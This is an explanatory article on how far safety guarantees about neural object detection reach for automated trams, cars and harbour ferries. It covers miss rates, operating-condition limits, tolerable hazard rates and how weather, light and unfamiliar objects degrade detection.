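# Formal safety guarantees for neural perception when conditions change: city trams, road vehicles and harbour vessels

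## Neural perception on trams, road vehicles and harbour vessels, and what a guarantee about it says

Automated trams, trains, cars and ferries depend on perception software, which turns data from cameras, lidar (distance measurement by laser) and radar into a list of nearby people, vehicles and obstacles. For camera images, this software is usually a neural network, a function with very many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs match the labels people have given to a set of images. Nobody writes a rule for what a cyclist looks like, so there is no such rule to check for mistakes. To find out how often the network will overlook a cyclist, engineers have to analyse the trained network mathematically or gather statistics on its errors. Both get harder when the weather, the light or the objects differ from those in the training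 and test data.

### From an image to a list of obstacles

An object detector is a network that outputs boxes. The original version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, has the simplest mechanism, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. The network treats the image as a grid of 7 × 7 cells and computes 30 numbers for each cell in a single pass. Ten of them give the position, size and confidence of two boxes, and the other twenty are probabilities for twenty classes of object. That makes 98 candidate boxes per image, most of them around nothing. The score of a box is a product:

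$$\text{score} = P(\text{class} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. In operation nobody knows the true box, so the score is only the network's estimate of this product.

Neighbouring cells often produce several boxes around one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit. It can also delete the box around a second person who stands close behind the first. Some newer detectors, including the one analysed in *YOLO26* (2026), output one box per object and skip this step. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that most ship detectors also build on YOLO or on DETR, a family that uses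 the transformer architecture.

A threshold then settles which boxes reach the braking and steering software. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards every box that scores lower. A miss, or false negative, occurs when an obstacle is present and the perception function reports none. A false alarm is a report of an obstacle that does not exist. Lowering the threshold trades misses for false alarms, and *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) derives the trade that minimises cost. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a box with score $s$ surrounds a real object, and let $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ be the costs of the two errors. The best threshold is the lowest score at which

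$$\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)} \ge \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If an engineer rates a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should report any box with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real. Among boxes right at that threshold, 99 in 100 are false alarms, and a tram that braked for all of them would stop too often to be useful to passengers. The best threshold can also vary with distance, because scores for distant objects may be systematically too high or too low.

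If the network produces no candidate box for an obstacle, lowering the confidence threshold will not recover it. A missed object has no confidence value, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so methods that correct confidence values do not help. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors also give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas outside their boxes. The output is therefore the same whether a stretch of track is clear or the network has missed something on it.

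Engineers commonly choose the threshold using data that resemble the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that did this and then used the same threshold in other conditions. Neither study could guarantee a miss rate in those conditions.

### A tram, a car and a ferry

In 2018, an automated Siemens tram carried passengers on 6 km of the Potsdam network with a safety driver on board. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema and colleagues, 2020) gives its normal braking deceleration as about 1.2 m/s², so its braking distance, $v^2/2a$, is about 80 m from 50 km/h. The emergency brake reaches 3 m/s², but it is likely to injure passengers who are not holding on, and the automated system never used it. The tram also cannot steer around obstacles. In tests, the system reliably detected a pram at just over 80 m. That left almost no margin at full speed,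 so the team limited the tram to 40 km/h on the approach to pedestrian crossings, which shortens the braking distance to about 51 m.

After detecting the pram, the system must also work out whether it is on the tram's own track, because people wait at the platform edge and poles stand very close to the rails. Palmer and colleagues projected every detection onto a map of the track. A one-degree error in a sensor's angle shifts the mapped position of an object 80 m away sideways by 1.4 m, roughly the distance between the rails. Sensors from the car industry performed badly in these surroundings. The radar mostly picked up power poles and sleepers, and its returns from pedestrians were lost among them. *RailSafeNet* (2025) addresses the same problem with a single camera image, by marking the rails, detecting objects and estimating how far each one is from the rails.

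*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) notes that trams running in the street encounter many of the same kinds of object as trucks and other road vehicles. A car can brake harder than a tram and can swerve, so it can detect an obstacle at a shorter distance and still avoid it. But swerving is safe only if the space alongside is free, so a car needs reliable detection in dense traffic over a wider area than the fixed strip a tram travels along. False alarms are also dangerous on the road, because braking suddenly for nothing risks a rear-end collision.

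A vessel has no brakes, so it needs more distance to stop than a tram at the same speed. The Greenhopper, a 12 m harbour bus for a 600 m crossing in the Danish city of Aalborg, travels at 3 knots, a brisk walking pace. In *Autonomy for Ferries and Harbour Buses*, Enevoldsen, Blanke and Galeazzi (2023) estimated from emergency-stop trials that it needs about 17.5 m to stop. The Potsdam tram would need about one metre from that speed. A ferry's path is also less predictable than a tram's, because wind and current push it sideways when it docks and, under the collision regulations at sea, a change of course is preferable to a change of speed.

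The camera also moves with the waves, and the water surface adds glare and reflections to the image. In *milliAmpere*, Brekke, Eide and colleagues describe a small passenger ferry they tested in a Trondheim canal with heavy and unpredictable traffic. Radar works there at long range, at night and in fog, but kayaks and small fibreglass or wooden boats reflect too little of it, so the team added lidar to find them. Swimmers are even harder to detect. According to *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026), a detector that has come to rely on boats' wakes fails on slow or stationary boats and raises false alarms on waves and reflections.

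On water, drawing a correct bounding box around a vessel but assigning it the wrong class can be as dangerous as missing the vessel. The rules for head-on and crossing encounters apply between two power-driven vessels, and different rules apply when one vessel is under sail. Leisure craft need not carry AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore call it crucial that the perception system can distinguish whether a vessel is under power, since the ferry cannot otherwise apply the right rule.

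### Why driverless metros came first

Railway engineers grade automation from 0, where a driver runs the train on sight, to 4, where there are no staff on board. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, includes the standard division of duties. Staff are responsible for preventing collisions with obstacles and people up to grade 2, and a technical system takes over that responsibility from grade 3.

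Metros have run at Grade 4 for decades. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport* counts more than sixty fully automated metro systems today. Most of them never had to recognise arbitrary obstacles from a moving train, because tunnels and platform doors keep people and objects out, and fixed sensors watch the places where they can still get in. In Nuremberg, an alarm goes off if someone enters the tunnel, and sensors in the track bed trigger braking if someone falls from the platform. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, write that closed systems like these can neglect unexpected obstacles, unlike open European railways.

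Trams are even less like metros. They run on sight among cars and pedestrians, and *A Survey on Future Railway Radio Communications Services* (2020) ranks them as the type of railway least likely to use automation. On open main lines, automation has reached the trial stage. *D38.4* (2026), a report from the European rail research programme Europe's Rail, covers 49 grade 4 runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands in the summer of 2025. The train carried stereo cameras and lidar, and a remote operator stood by to take over. The trial is good evidence that the chain from sensor to brake can work on an open line, but almost no evidence about an obstacle that turns up once in ten thousand runs. Engineers call such cases the long tail, and Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL*, a German project on road and rail that runs until 2028, describes them as too rare to test at reasonable cost and too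 frequent to ignore.

### Four ways in which conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training or test data and those met in operation. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) divides it into semantic shift, where new categories of object appear, and covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but other features of the image change. Bounding a miss rate requires a finer division, because different changes affect that rate in different ways.

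| What changes | On rails | In a harbour | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of known conditions | A tram with mostly summer test data runs through November, when evenings are dark and wet | In July, kayaks that were rare in the April test data fill the canal | The rate in each condition stays put, but the mix changes |
| Appearance of known objects | Snow covers parked cars and pedestrians' coats | Low sun turns a familiar kayak into a dark outline | The rate for these objects changes by an unknown amount |
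| The objects themselves | A rental scooter lies across the rails, and the training data contain none | An inflatable toy drifts into the ferry's path | No measured rate exists |
| The sensors | A workshop moves a camera higher up the windscreen | Salt dries on the lens | Every rate may change at once |

A change in frequency is the most tractable of these. If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of all encounters and the miss rate within it is $m_c$, the overall miss rate is

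$$m = \sum_c w_c\, m_c$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 1 per cent of kayaks in ordinary light and 10 per cent against low sun. If low sun makes up 5 per cent of encounters, the overall rate is 1.45 per cent. If it makes up 40 per cent, as it might on a winter commuter route, the rate is 4.6 per cent, although the network and the kayaks are the same. Anyone who knows the new shares can compute the new rate. In the other three rows of the table, the $m_c$ themselves are wrong or missing and cannot be computed from the old data.

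The Potsdam tram is a real example for the sensor row. Its cameras, mounted high on the windscreen, sometimes failed to detect objects close to the vehicle.

The boundaries between these kinds of change depend on the data as much as on the world. Low sun is a change of frequency if the test set contained some of it and a change of appearance if it contained none. Several changes also tend to occur together, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns against treating their causes as independent. A shift can also happen suddenly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car that takes a tunnel under a river because its usual bridge is closed.

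### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about perception has four parts, and nobody can check a claim that leaves one out. The property is what must hold, for instance that the detector reports a box around a kayak with an IoU of at least 0.5. The coverage is the set of images, or the probability distribution over encounters, for which the property holds. The confidence is the probability, over the samples engineers might have collected, that their method yields a true bound. The assumptions are whatever else must be true of the vehicle and its surroundings.

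Suppose a kayak crosses ahead of a harbour ferry on a clear evening, with the sun low behind the kayak. Engineers could offer three quite different guarantees about this situation.

One is a proof for every input in a set. It starts from a single photograph $x_0$ in which the detector finds the kayak. The engineers define a set $S$ of altered images, say $x_0$ with added glare of a specified shape and any strength up to 20 per cent of full brightness. They then prove that

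$$\text{for every } x \in S:\ \text{the detector reports the kayak}$$

The proof uses no sampling, so it has no statistical confidence level; it holds if the proof software is correct. It covers every strength of glare up to the limit, including those no test would have tried, but it does not cover glare of 21 per cent or a different kayak. It gives no miss rate, because it contains no information on how often an evening on the water produces an image in $S$. The most important assumption is that the formula for glare resembles real glare.

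A probability bound works from real encounters. The engineers record several hundred kayaks against low sun on the ferry's route, count the misses and conclude that

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{kayak, low sun}) \le 0.02 \quad \text{with 95 per cent confidence}$$

The 2 per cent is an upper bound on the average miss rate for future kayaks. The 95 per cent means that if the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, with new recordings each time, at least 95 per cent of the bounds they computed would be true. The recordings contain glare as it actually occurred, so nobody needs a formula for it. Because the bound is on an average, it does not limit the chance of missing the particular kayak now ahead of the ferry, and the misses could all be of low grey kayaks. The bound is also guaranteed only if future encounters come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and distribution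 shift breaks that assumption.

Passengers and kayakers care whether the ferry as a whole strikes kayaks less often than a stated number of times per operating hour. That collision rate depends on the detector's miss rate, but also on the number of kayaks the ferry meets in an hour (each encounter is one demand on the perception function), the chance that the lidar finds what the camera missed, the stopping distance, and what the kayaker does. It also depends on how long the misses last. A miss in one video frame is harmless if the detector finds the kayak in the next, but glare persists, and during ten seconds of misses a ferry at 3 knots moves about 15 m closer.

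Published claims often cover more than the detector but less than the whole vehicle. Gleirscher and colleagues analyse an obstacle detection function for driverless freight trains that combines three modules with two channels each. They conclude that its hazard rate, the rate at which it reports no obstacle although one is present, can be acceptable "under certain not unreasonable assumptions". Their assumptions include that the channels fail independently, for which they propose a statistical test, and that rigorous development has removed systematic hardware and software faults from everything except obstacle recognition. The calculation does not cover whether the train can stop in time after a correct report.

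## Setting the operating conditions and the failure rate to be met

A perception guarantee holds for stated conditions. For a vehicle in service, those conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of places, weather, light, traffic and speeds in which a system may operate. For automated trains, *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (2026) includes the infrastructure, the surroundings of the line, the operating rules and the weather in the ODD. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn*, which describes a German project on driverless regional trains, adds the people and other systems that interact with the train. The project also looked for ways to monitor the ODD, because its limits protect people only if someone notices when the vehicle crosses them.

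### Limits that an instrument can check

"No operation in heavy fog" is hard to enforce because people can disagree about whether fog is heavy. "Visibility of at least 300 m" is better, provided the ODD also states which instrument measures it and what the vehicle does when the reading falls below that.

The limits should follow from the vehicle's stopping distance. The Potsdam tram needs about 80 m to stop from 50 km/h with normal braking, so a visibility of 100 m might seem enough. But meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast against the sky. If visibility is $V$, the share of contrast left at distance $d$ is

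$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

A pedestrian 80 m away keeps 9 per cent of their contrast when visibility is 100 m and 45 per cent when it is 300 m. No operating limit should go beyond the conditions in the test data, however good the brakes are.

The limits in the next two tables are invented. The first is for a street tram with the Potsdam tram's brakes.

| Variable | Permitted range | Who or what measures it | Action outside the range |
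|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 300 m | Fog sensors at three points on the line | Slow to 20 km/h |
| Light at the rails | At least 5 lux | Light sensor on the tram | Slow to 20 km/h |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Rain gauges along the line | Slow to 30 km/h |
| Low sun | Never both under 10° high and within 25° of straight ahead | Computer, from clock, position and heading | Slow to 20 km/h |
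| People within 3 m of the track | Up to 15 per 100 m | Fixed cameras, checked by control-room staff | A driver takes over |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h | Wheel sensors | Automatic braking |

A tram that leaves its permitted operating conditions can slow down or stop, but a ferry that stops in mid-channel drifts with the wind and current. A 600 m crossing at 3 knots takes about six and a half minutes, so a harbour crossing needs stricter limits for leaving the quay than for completing the trip.

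| Variable | To leave the quay | To continue across | Who or what measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 500 m | At least 350 m | Fog sensor on each quay |
| Light | At least 50 lux | At least 20 lux | Light sensor on the mast |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Up to 10 mm per hour | Rain gauge on the quay |
| Low sun | None ahead at any point in the crossing | As planned | Computer, from timetable and route |
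| Wave height | Up to 0.3 m | Up to 0.5 m | Buoy in the channel |
| Craft within 300 m | Up to 8 | Up to 12 | Harbour staff with shore radar and cameras |

The ferry can stop in under 20 m, so its visibility limit depends mainly on other boats. A motorboat at 20 knots covers about 310 m in 30 seconds.

Sun angle is the easiest variable to check, because a computer can calculate it years ahead. Traffic density is the hardest. The pedestrian count has to come from a source other than the tram's own detector, because every person the detector missed would lower the count, and the tram would appear to be within its operating limits just when its perception was failing. The limits also need a margin for weather, because a fog sensor can measure clear air while fog lies on the line a kilometre away.

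Conditions also occur in combination, and a detector that copes with rain and darkness separately may still fail in rain after dark. Six variables with three bands each give 729 combinations. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, favour dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs". Engineers then check that the training data represent each micro-ODD and that the detector performs well in it. This gives a separate miss rate for each one, but many of the 729 combinations will have few recordings or none. Merging combinations provides more recordings per group, but a good average for the group can hide poor performance in one of its combinations.

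### Objects missing from the list

"Unfamiliar object" cannot go into such a table, because unfamiliarity depends on what was in the training set and no trackside instrument can measure it. An operator can suspend a tram service for fog, but not for an object that nobody has thought of. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a keynote on the same project, gives the example of a shopping trolley that the ODD did not include. Excluding the trolley keeps the written guarantee true but does not protect a train that hits one.

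A fallback is to define obstacles by size, position and motion, regardless of type. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway*, Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022) similarly count anything in the clearance profile, the space a train needs to pass, if it can affect the train's movement. They also count anything near the track, within the stopping distance, that could realistically enter that space. They then sort obstacles by whether they can move, whether they are already in the profile and whether they endanger the train. A version for trams might cover any solid body at least 30 cm high that is within half a metre of the tram's path, or that would enter that path within six seconds at its present speed and direction.

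Engineers can test against this definition by placing crates, suitcases and foam blocks of known size at known positions, and lidar can measure an object without recognising it. But the definition doesn't specify appearance. A black suitcase and a white one of the same size both meet it, and the detector may miss only the black one. The test objects therefore have to vary in colour, texture and material, and someone still has to argue that they represent the objects nobody thought of.

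Size is also a poor guide to danger. Rosić and colleagues point out that the risk from a cardboard box depends partly on its contents. They also warn against treating every object as the worst case, because emergency braking can derail a train and an unstaffed train takes longer to get moving again. The 30 cm limit could miss a person lying on the rails, who may be lower than that, but a lower limit would also pick up a lot of litter. On the water, only a swimmer's head may be visible, and it is about as high as a small wave, so swimmers need their own entry with their own tests.

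### Choosing the tolerable hazard rate

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest accepted frequency, per operating hour, of a dangerous failure, which here means a missed detection. For freight trains at up to 120 km/h, Gleirscher and colleagues use $10^{-7}$ per hour. At that rate, 100 such trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would average one failure in 20 years.

Gleirscher and colleagues take the failure rate from an earlier analysis by Rangra and colleagues. It corresponds to safety integrity level 3 on the railway scale from 1 to 4, where a higher level means a lower permitted failure rate and stricter development rules. The justification is that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. The German project ATO-RISK also found level 3 to be the strictest requirement, and it described conditions in which a lower level might be enough.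 Gleirscher and colleagues chose the 120 km/h limit because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds, not because of the severity of a crash.

Most of the people trains kill are outside the train, but the freight argument is based on those on board. According to Rosić and colleagues, collisions account for only about 1 per cent of casualties on European railways. Trains kill between 250 and 300 people a year at level crossings and more than 600 others on the tracks, excluding suicides. A freight train is as dangerous to a trespasser as a passenger train of the same weight and speed. Zeller distinguishes between the need to detect heavy obstacles, which protects passengers, and the need to detect people on the track, which protects those people. He suggests that public acceptance probably depends on protecting people on the track.

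All these analyses cover main-line trains, including freight and regional trains, so a tram or ferry operator cannot simply copy their figures. A street tram mostly endangers pedestrians and cyclists, as well as standing passengers who fall when it brakes hard. It is slower than a main-line train, which makes each collision less severe, but it meets far more people. A harbour ferry that hits a kayak endangers the kayaker, while a collision with a ship endangers everyone on board. Trams and ferries probably each need at least two hazard rates, one for people in the path and one for heavy obstacles.

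European railway rules allow three ways to justify such a rate: an established code of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit estimate of the risk. Thomas and Conrad find no accepted code for safety-critical machine learning, and they consider driverless metros too protected to serve as a comparison. ATO-RISK estimated the risk explicitly. Braband and colleagues explain in the proceedings *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023), that Germany lacked the data for a fully numerical analysis. They used a risk matrix that sorts accidents by typical severity, then checked the results against a separate analysis of human reliability. Thomas and Conrad report that the resulting requirements ranged from level 1 to, in exceptional cases, level 3.

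An estimate of this kind can take account of other safeguards. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) does so for the software that drives the train, though it leaves perception to a separate part of the programme. If that software goes too fast, an independent train protection system brakes the train, so the software can have a weaker requirement. Nothing comparable protects a pedestrian from a tram that has not detected them, except the pedestrian's own ability to get out of the way. If a fraction $q$ of misses leads to serious harm, and $R$ is the tolerable rate of such harm, then

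$$\text{tolerable hazard rate} = \frac{R}{q}$$

With an invented $R$ of $10^{-8}$ per hour, the requirement on the detector is $10^{-7}$ per hour if $q$ is 0.1 and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ if $q$ is 0.5. Counting on pedestrians to get out of the way makes the requirement five times weaker in this example, so an assessor should ask for evidence for $q$.

### From an hourly rate to a single encounter

Engineers test a detector on encounters, so they need a miss probability per encounter, or demand. If $\lambda$ is the number of demands per hour, the permitted probability is

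$$p = \frac{\text{tolerable hazard rate}}{\lambda}$$

Gleirscher and colleagues assume 2 demands in 24 hours, including times when fog or a covered sensor degrades the images. Dividing the hourly failure limit of $10^{-7}$ by this demand rate gives $10^{-7} / (2/24)$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per demand. They judged that no single image classifier could get below 0.02, so their design combines several. Under the same hourly limit, a street tram with 20 demands an hour would be allowed only $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per demand, which is 240 times stricter.

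The safe.trAIn project's target looks far weaker. Zeller gives it as a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, which he equates with one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. His reason is that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. A survey by Rosić and colleagues gives a rough idea of how rarely. They asked 68 Serbian train drivers, with an average of 21.7 years' experience, about collisions and near misses with trains, people, animals, vehicles and objects. The drivers recalled 743 events, about one every two years per driver. If a driver spends 1,000 hours a year at the controls, that is 0.0005 demands per hour.

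| Vehicle | Demands per hour | Permitted miss probability at $10^{-7}$ per hour | Average time between misses at 1 per cent per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-line train, from Serbian drivers' memories | 0.0005 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 200,000 hours |
| Freight train, as Gleirscher and colleagues assume | 0.083 | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,200 hours |
| Street tram, assumed | 20 | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5 hours |

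The drivers relied on memory, often gave approximate frequencies and may have forgotten minor events. Even so, much of the gap between 1 per cent and one in a million comes from different assumptions about how often a train meets an obstacle. The 1 per cent target may be defensible for a regional train, but a street tram that met the same target would miss an obstacle every five hours.

All these figures depend on what counts as one demand. Consecutive video frames do not count as separate demands, because their errors can be correlated. At ten frames per second, an eight-second approach to a pedestrian produces 80 frames. If the detector missed 10 per cent of frames independently, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 80 would be $10^{-80}$, which is unrealistically low. Glare persists from frame to frame. If it hides the pedestrian throughout one approach in 50, the miss probability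 per encounter is at least 2 per cent, however many frames the camera records. Repeat encounters can mislead in the same way, since passing the same parked van 40 times a day does not test a tram on 40 different vans.

In a workable definition, a demand begins when an obstacle is in the path or about to enter it, and ends when the path is clear. The detector succeeds only if it reports the obstacle early enough for normal braking and keeps reporting it. Engineers can count five people crossing together as one demand or five, provided they count encounters on the route and misses in the tests the same way. Otherwise, they cannot use the two numbers in the same formula.

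The definition also determines how hard the target is to meet. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the people a tram meets would move away without any braking. Counting only the remaining one reduces 20 demands an hour to 0.02 and raises the permitted miss probability to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. But engineers would then have to measure the miss probability for people who would have stayed in the path, and nobody can directly observe who they are. These people may be lying down, very young or drunk, and may be harder to detect than the average pedestrian.

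### Whether a driver or skipper should set the target

The target can also be that the system performs at least as well as a person. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that European rules permit this, because a driver can count as a reference system with an acceptable safety record. Rosić and colleagues treat matching drivers as the basic requirement, and safe.trAIn set out to be "overall as good as driver". Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* also requires sensors and detection to be at least as capable as a driver, and requires that heavy rain, fog, snow and darkness not significantly impair the sensors. The requirement on weather and darkness is stricter than matching a driver, since fog and darkness impair drivers too.

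Estimates of how well drivers perform vary widely. Thomas and Conrad write that a simple assumption of $10^{-3}$ human errors per hour leads to fairly demanding targets. An accident study that Tagiew and Balaji cite found that drivers could avoid only about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and about 12 per cent in all conditions. Yet the Serbian drivers recalled 255 near misses with people and 53 collisions, which would mean that 83 per cent of these events ended without a collision. In some of the near misses, the person may have stepped aside.

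None of these figures is a detection rate. A driver may see someone clearly at 300 m and still hit them because the train needs 800 m to stop. If a regulator treated the 28 per cent as a benchmark for detection, a system could meet it while overlooking people whom any driver would have seen, warned with the horn and braked for.

Simulator tests come closer to measuring detection. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide and appeared about 800 m ahead. The data include reaction times and distances, but neither the project report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is needed to calculate a miss probability. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and one route had eight in about 31 km, so they were probably more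 alert than on an ordinary shift.

A human benchmark depends heavily on conditions. In field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. With normal braking, the Potsdam tram cannot stop from 50 km/h in 60 m, so a system that only matched those drivers at night would detect some pedestrians too late. Street lighting may help a tram driver, but the target still needs a minimum detection distance based on the brakes rather than on human performance. Unlike a group of drivers, the vehicles in a fleet may all run the same network, so if one tram misses a type of obstacle, all of them may miss it.

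The German standards body DIN (2025) has published DIN SPEC 91516, a specification for measuring driver performance. DIN says it covers terms, metrics and measurement methods, which should at least make future figures comparable. Skippers need separate trials. They look for low kayaks in every direction, can use radar and often turn instead of stopping, so distances measured from a train cab reveal little about them. A useful trial would send kayaks and floating dummies across a ferry's route at times unknown to the skipper, in each condition the ODD permits, and record every one the skipper failed to report.

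## Measuring how weather, light and unfamiliar objects degrade detection

Engineers can find out whether a detector meets its target only by measuring its miss rate in each condition the operational design domain (ODD) permits. Fog, rain, darkness and low sun degrade sensor data in different ways, and weather that makes a camera unusable may hardly affect radar.

### How each condition damages the data

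| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker echoes, and false ones from nearby droplets | Little effect |
| Rain, snow and spray | Streaks in the air, drops on the lens | False echoes, and a wet cover weakens the beam | Some loss, mostly at short wavelengths |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels, objects reduced to outlines | Sunlight hides weak echoes | No effect |
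| Night | Noise and motion blur | No loss | No effect |
| Open water | Glare and reflections | Unwanted echoes from waves | Echoes from waves can hide small boats |

Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to the camera, but a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. If visibility is $V$, the share of the pulse that survives the trip to an object at distance $d$ and back is roughly

$$0.05^{\,2d/V}$$

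because fog weakens the near-infrared light of a lidar about as much as visible light. For an object 80 m away, 20 per cent of the pulse survives when visibility is 300 m, but less than 1 per cent when it is 100 m. Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through almost unchanged.

Raindrops are much bigger than fog droplets and do weaken short radar waves. Pieper, Bogner and colleagues write in *Analysis of 3D LiDAR and 1D FMCW Radar Effectiveness for Distance Estimation* that compact car-type radars, with wavelengths of about 4 mm, cope less well with bad weather than high-power marine radar. They add that vessels must not use marine radar inside harbours, because it can disturb the instruments of the local traffic service. A drop on a camera lens bends the light and replaces the view of the kayak with a small, blurred image of another part of the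 scene, and it can stay in place for many frames.

A camera pixel can register only so much light. When low sun exceeds that limit, a bright object and a slightly darker one both produce the maximum value, and no software can recover the difference. A shorter exposure avoids this but leaves a backlit kayak as a dark outline. At night there is too little light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. That variation is 1 per cent at 10,000 photons but 10 per cent at 100, which can hide a pedestrian in a dark coat.

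Software that cleans up sensor data can also remove an obstacle. To measure the distance to a quay, Pieper and colleagues fitted a plane to the lidar echoes from the water around their vessel. They then discarded every point below the plane or within wave height above it, along with every surface tilted more than about 10 degrees from vertical. This filter works for detecting a quay but could remove a swimmer's head from the data.

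Even at noon in clear weather, radar made a dangerous error in a trial in the port of Emden by overestimating how much room a vessel had. The vessel approached a steel quay six times and then turned to run alongside it. Wooden planking stood about 1.8 m in front of the steel, but at distances beyond 30 m the radar mostly reported the steel behind it. The average error was 1.1 m for radar and 0.42 m for lidar. Part of the cause was that the radar software discarded weak echoes.

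Strong reflectors also masked weaker ones on the Potsdam tram's radar, so radar cannot simply replace a camera that can no longer detect a person in fog.

### Adding bad weather to clear images

Recording enough boats in every kind of weather could take years, so researchers often degrade clear images by computer instead. They call each type of degradation, such as fog or noise added at a stated severity, a corruption. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of four detector families on 25 corruptions, each at five severities. The work extends *Navigating the Waters of Object Detection* (2024), which used 15 corruptions.

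The images came from three existing datasets: SeaShips (7,000 images from cameras on shore), SMD (videos from Singapore) and SSAVE (827 images of Belgian waterways). Wang and colleagues trained each detector five times on clear images and averaged the results.

Their measure of quality is average precision. To compute it, software sorts a detector's boxes by score and works down the list. At each step it records recall and precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the average of precision over the whole range of recall, and mAP50 is its mean over all classes when a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.5. For each corruption, Wang and colleagues report

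$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{average mAP50 over the five severities}}{\text{mAP50 on clear images}}$$

The table shows this share as a percentage for four of the detectors on SeaShips. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x are the smallest and largest models in the YOLOv8 family, and RT-DETR is a transformer.

| Corruption | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | RT-DETR-R50 | NanoDet-Plus-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.6 |
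| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 72.5 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 88.7 |
| Gaussian noise, as in low light | 76.1 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 59.3 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| Low contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 93.8 | 49.2 |
| Low contrast and drops | 40.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 25.9 |
| Frost and fog | 41.7 | 60.4 | 56.3 | 24.3 |

Combined conditions degrade detection more than their separate effects suggest. RT-DETR-R50 retains 99.3 per cent with drops on the lens and 93.8 per cent in low contrast. With both, it retains only 68 per cent, compared with the 93 per cent expected if the two effects multiplied. Testing the two conditions separately would not have revealed this loss, which is strong evidence for testing combinations of conditions in the ODD.

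A test on clear images also does not identify the more robust detector. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x both reach an mAP50 of 99.3 per cent on clear SeaShips images. Averaged over all corruptions, YOLOv8n retains 79 per cent of its score and the larger YOLOv8x retains 85 per cent, but YOLOv8x runs at about a third of the speed. No detector in the table is best in all conditions. RT-DETR-R50 handles low contrast far better than the others but is the worst of the four in rain.

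Comparing detectors or datasets by the share of the score retained under corruption can be misleading when their clear-image scores differ. YOLOv8n's average score under corruption is about 60 per cent on SSAVE and 70 per cent on SMD, even though it retains more of its clear-image score on SSAVE (75 per cent, against 71 per cent on SMD). This is because its clear-image score is only 80 per cent on SSAVE, against 98.5 per cent on SMD.

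The high figures for fog and glare are probably too optimistic. The fog corruption comes from an older image classification benchmark and adds haze to the whole image regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The largest simulated glare is a disc about a sixth of the image height across, with four thin spikes, but glare from low sun over water can cover much more of the image. SeaShips contains only six types of ship, the smallest being fishing boats, so the results do not cover kayaks or swimmers. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

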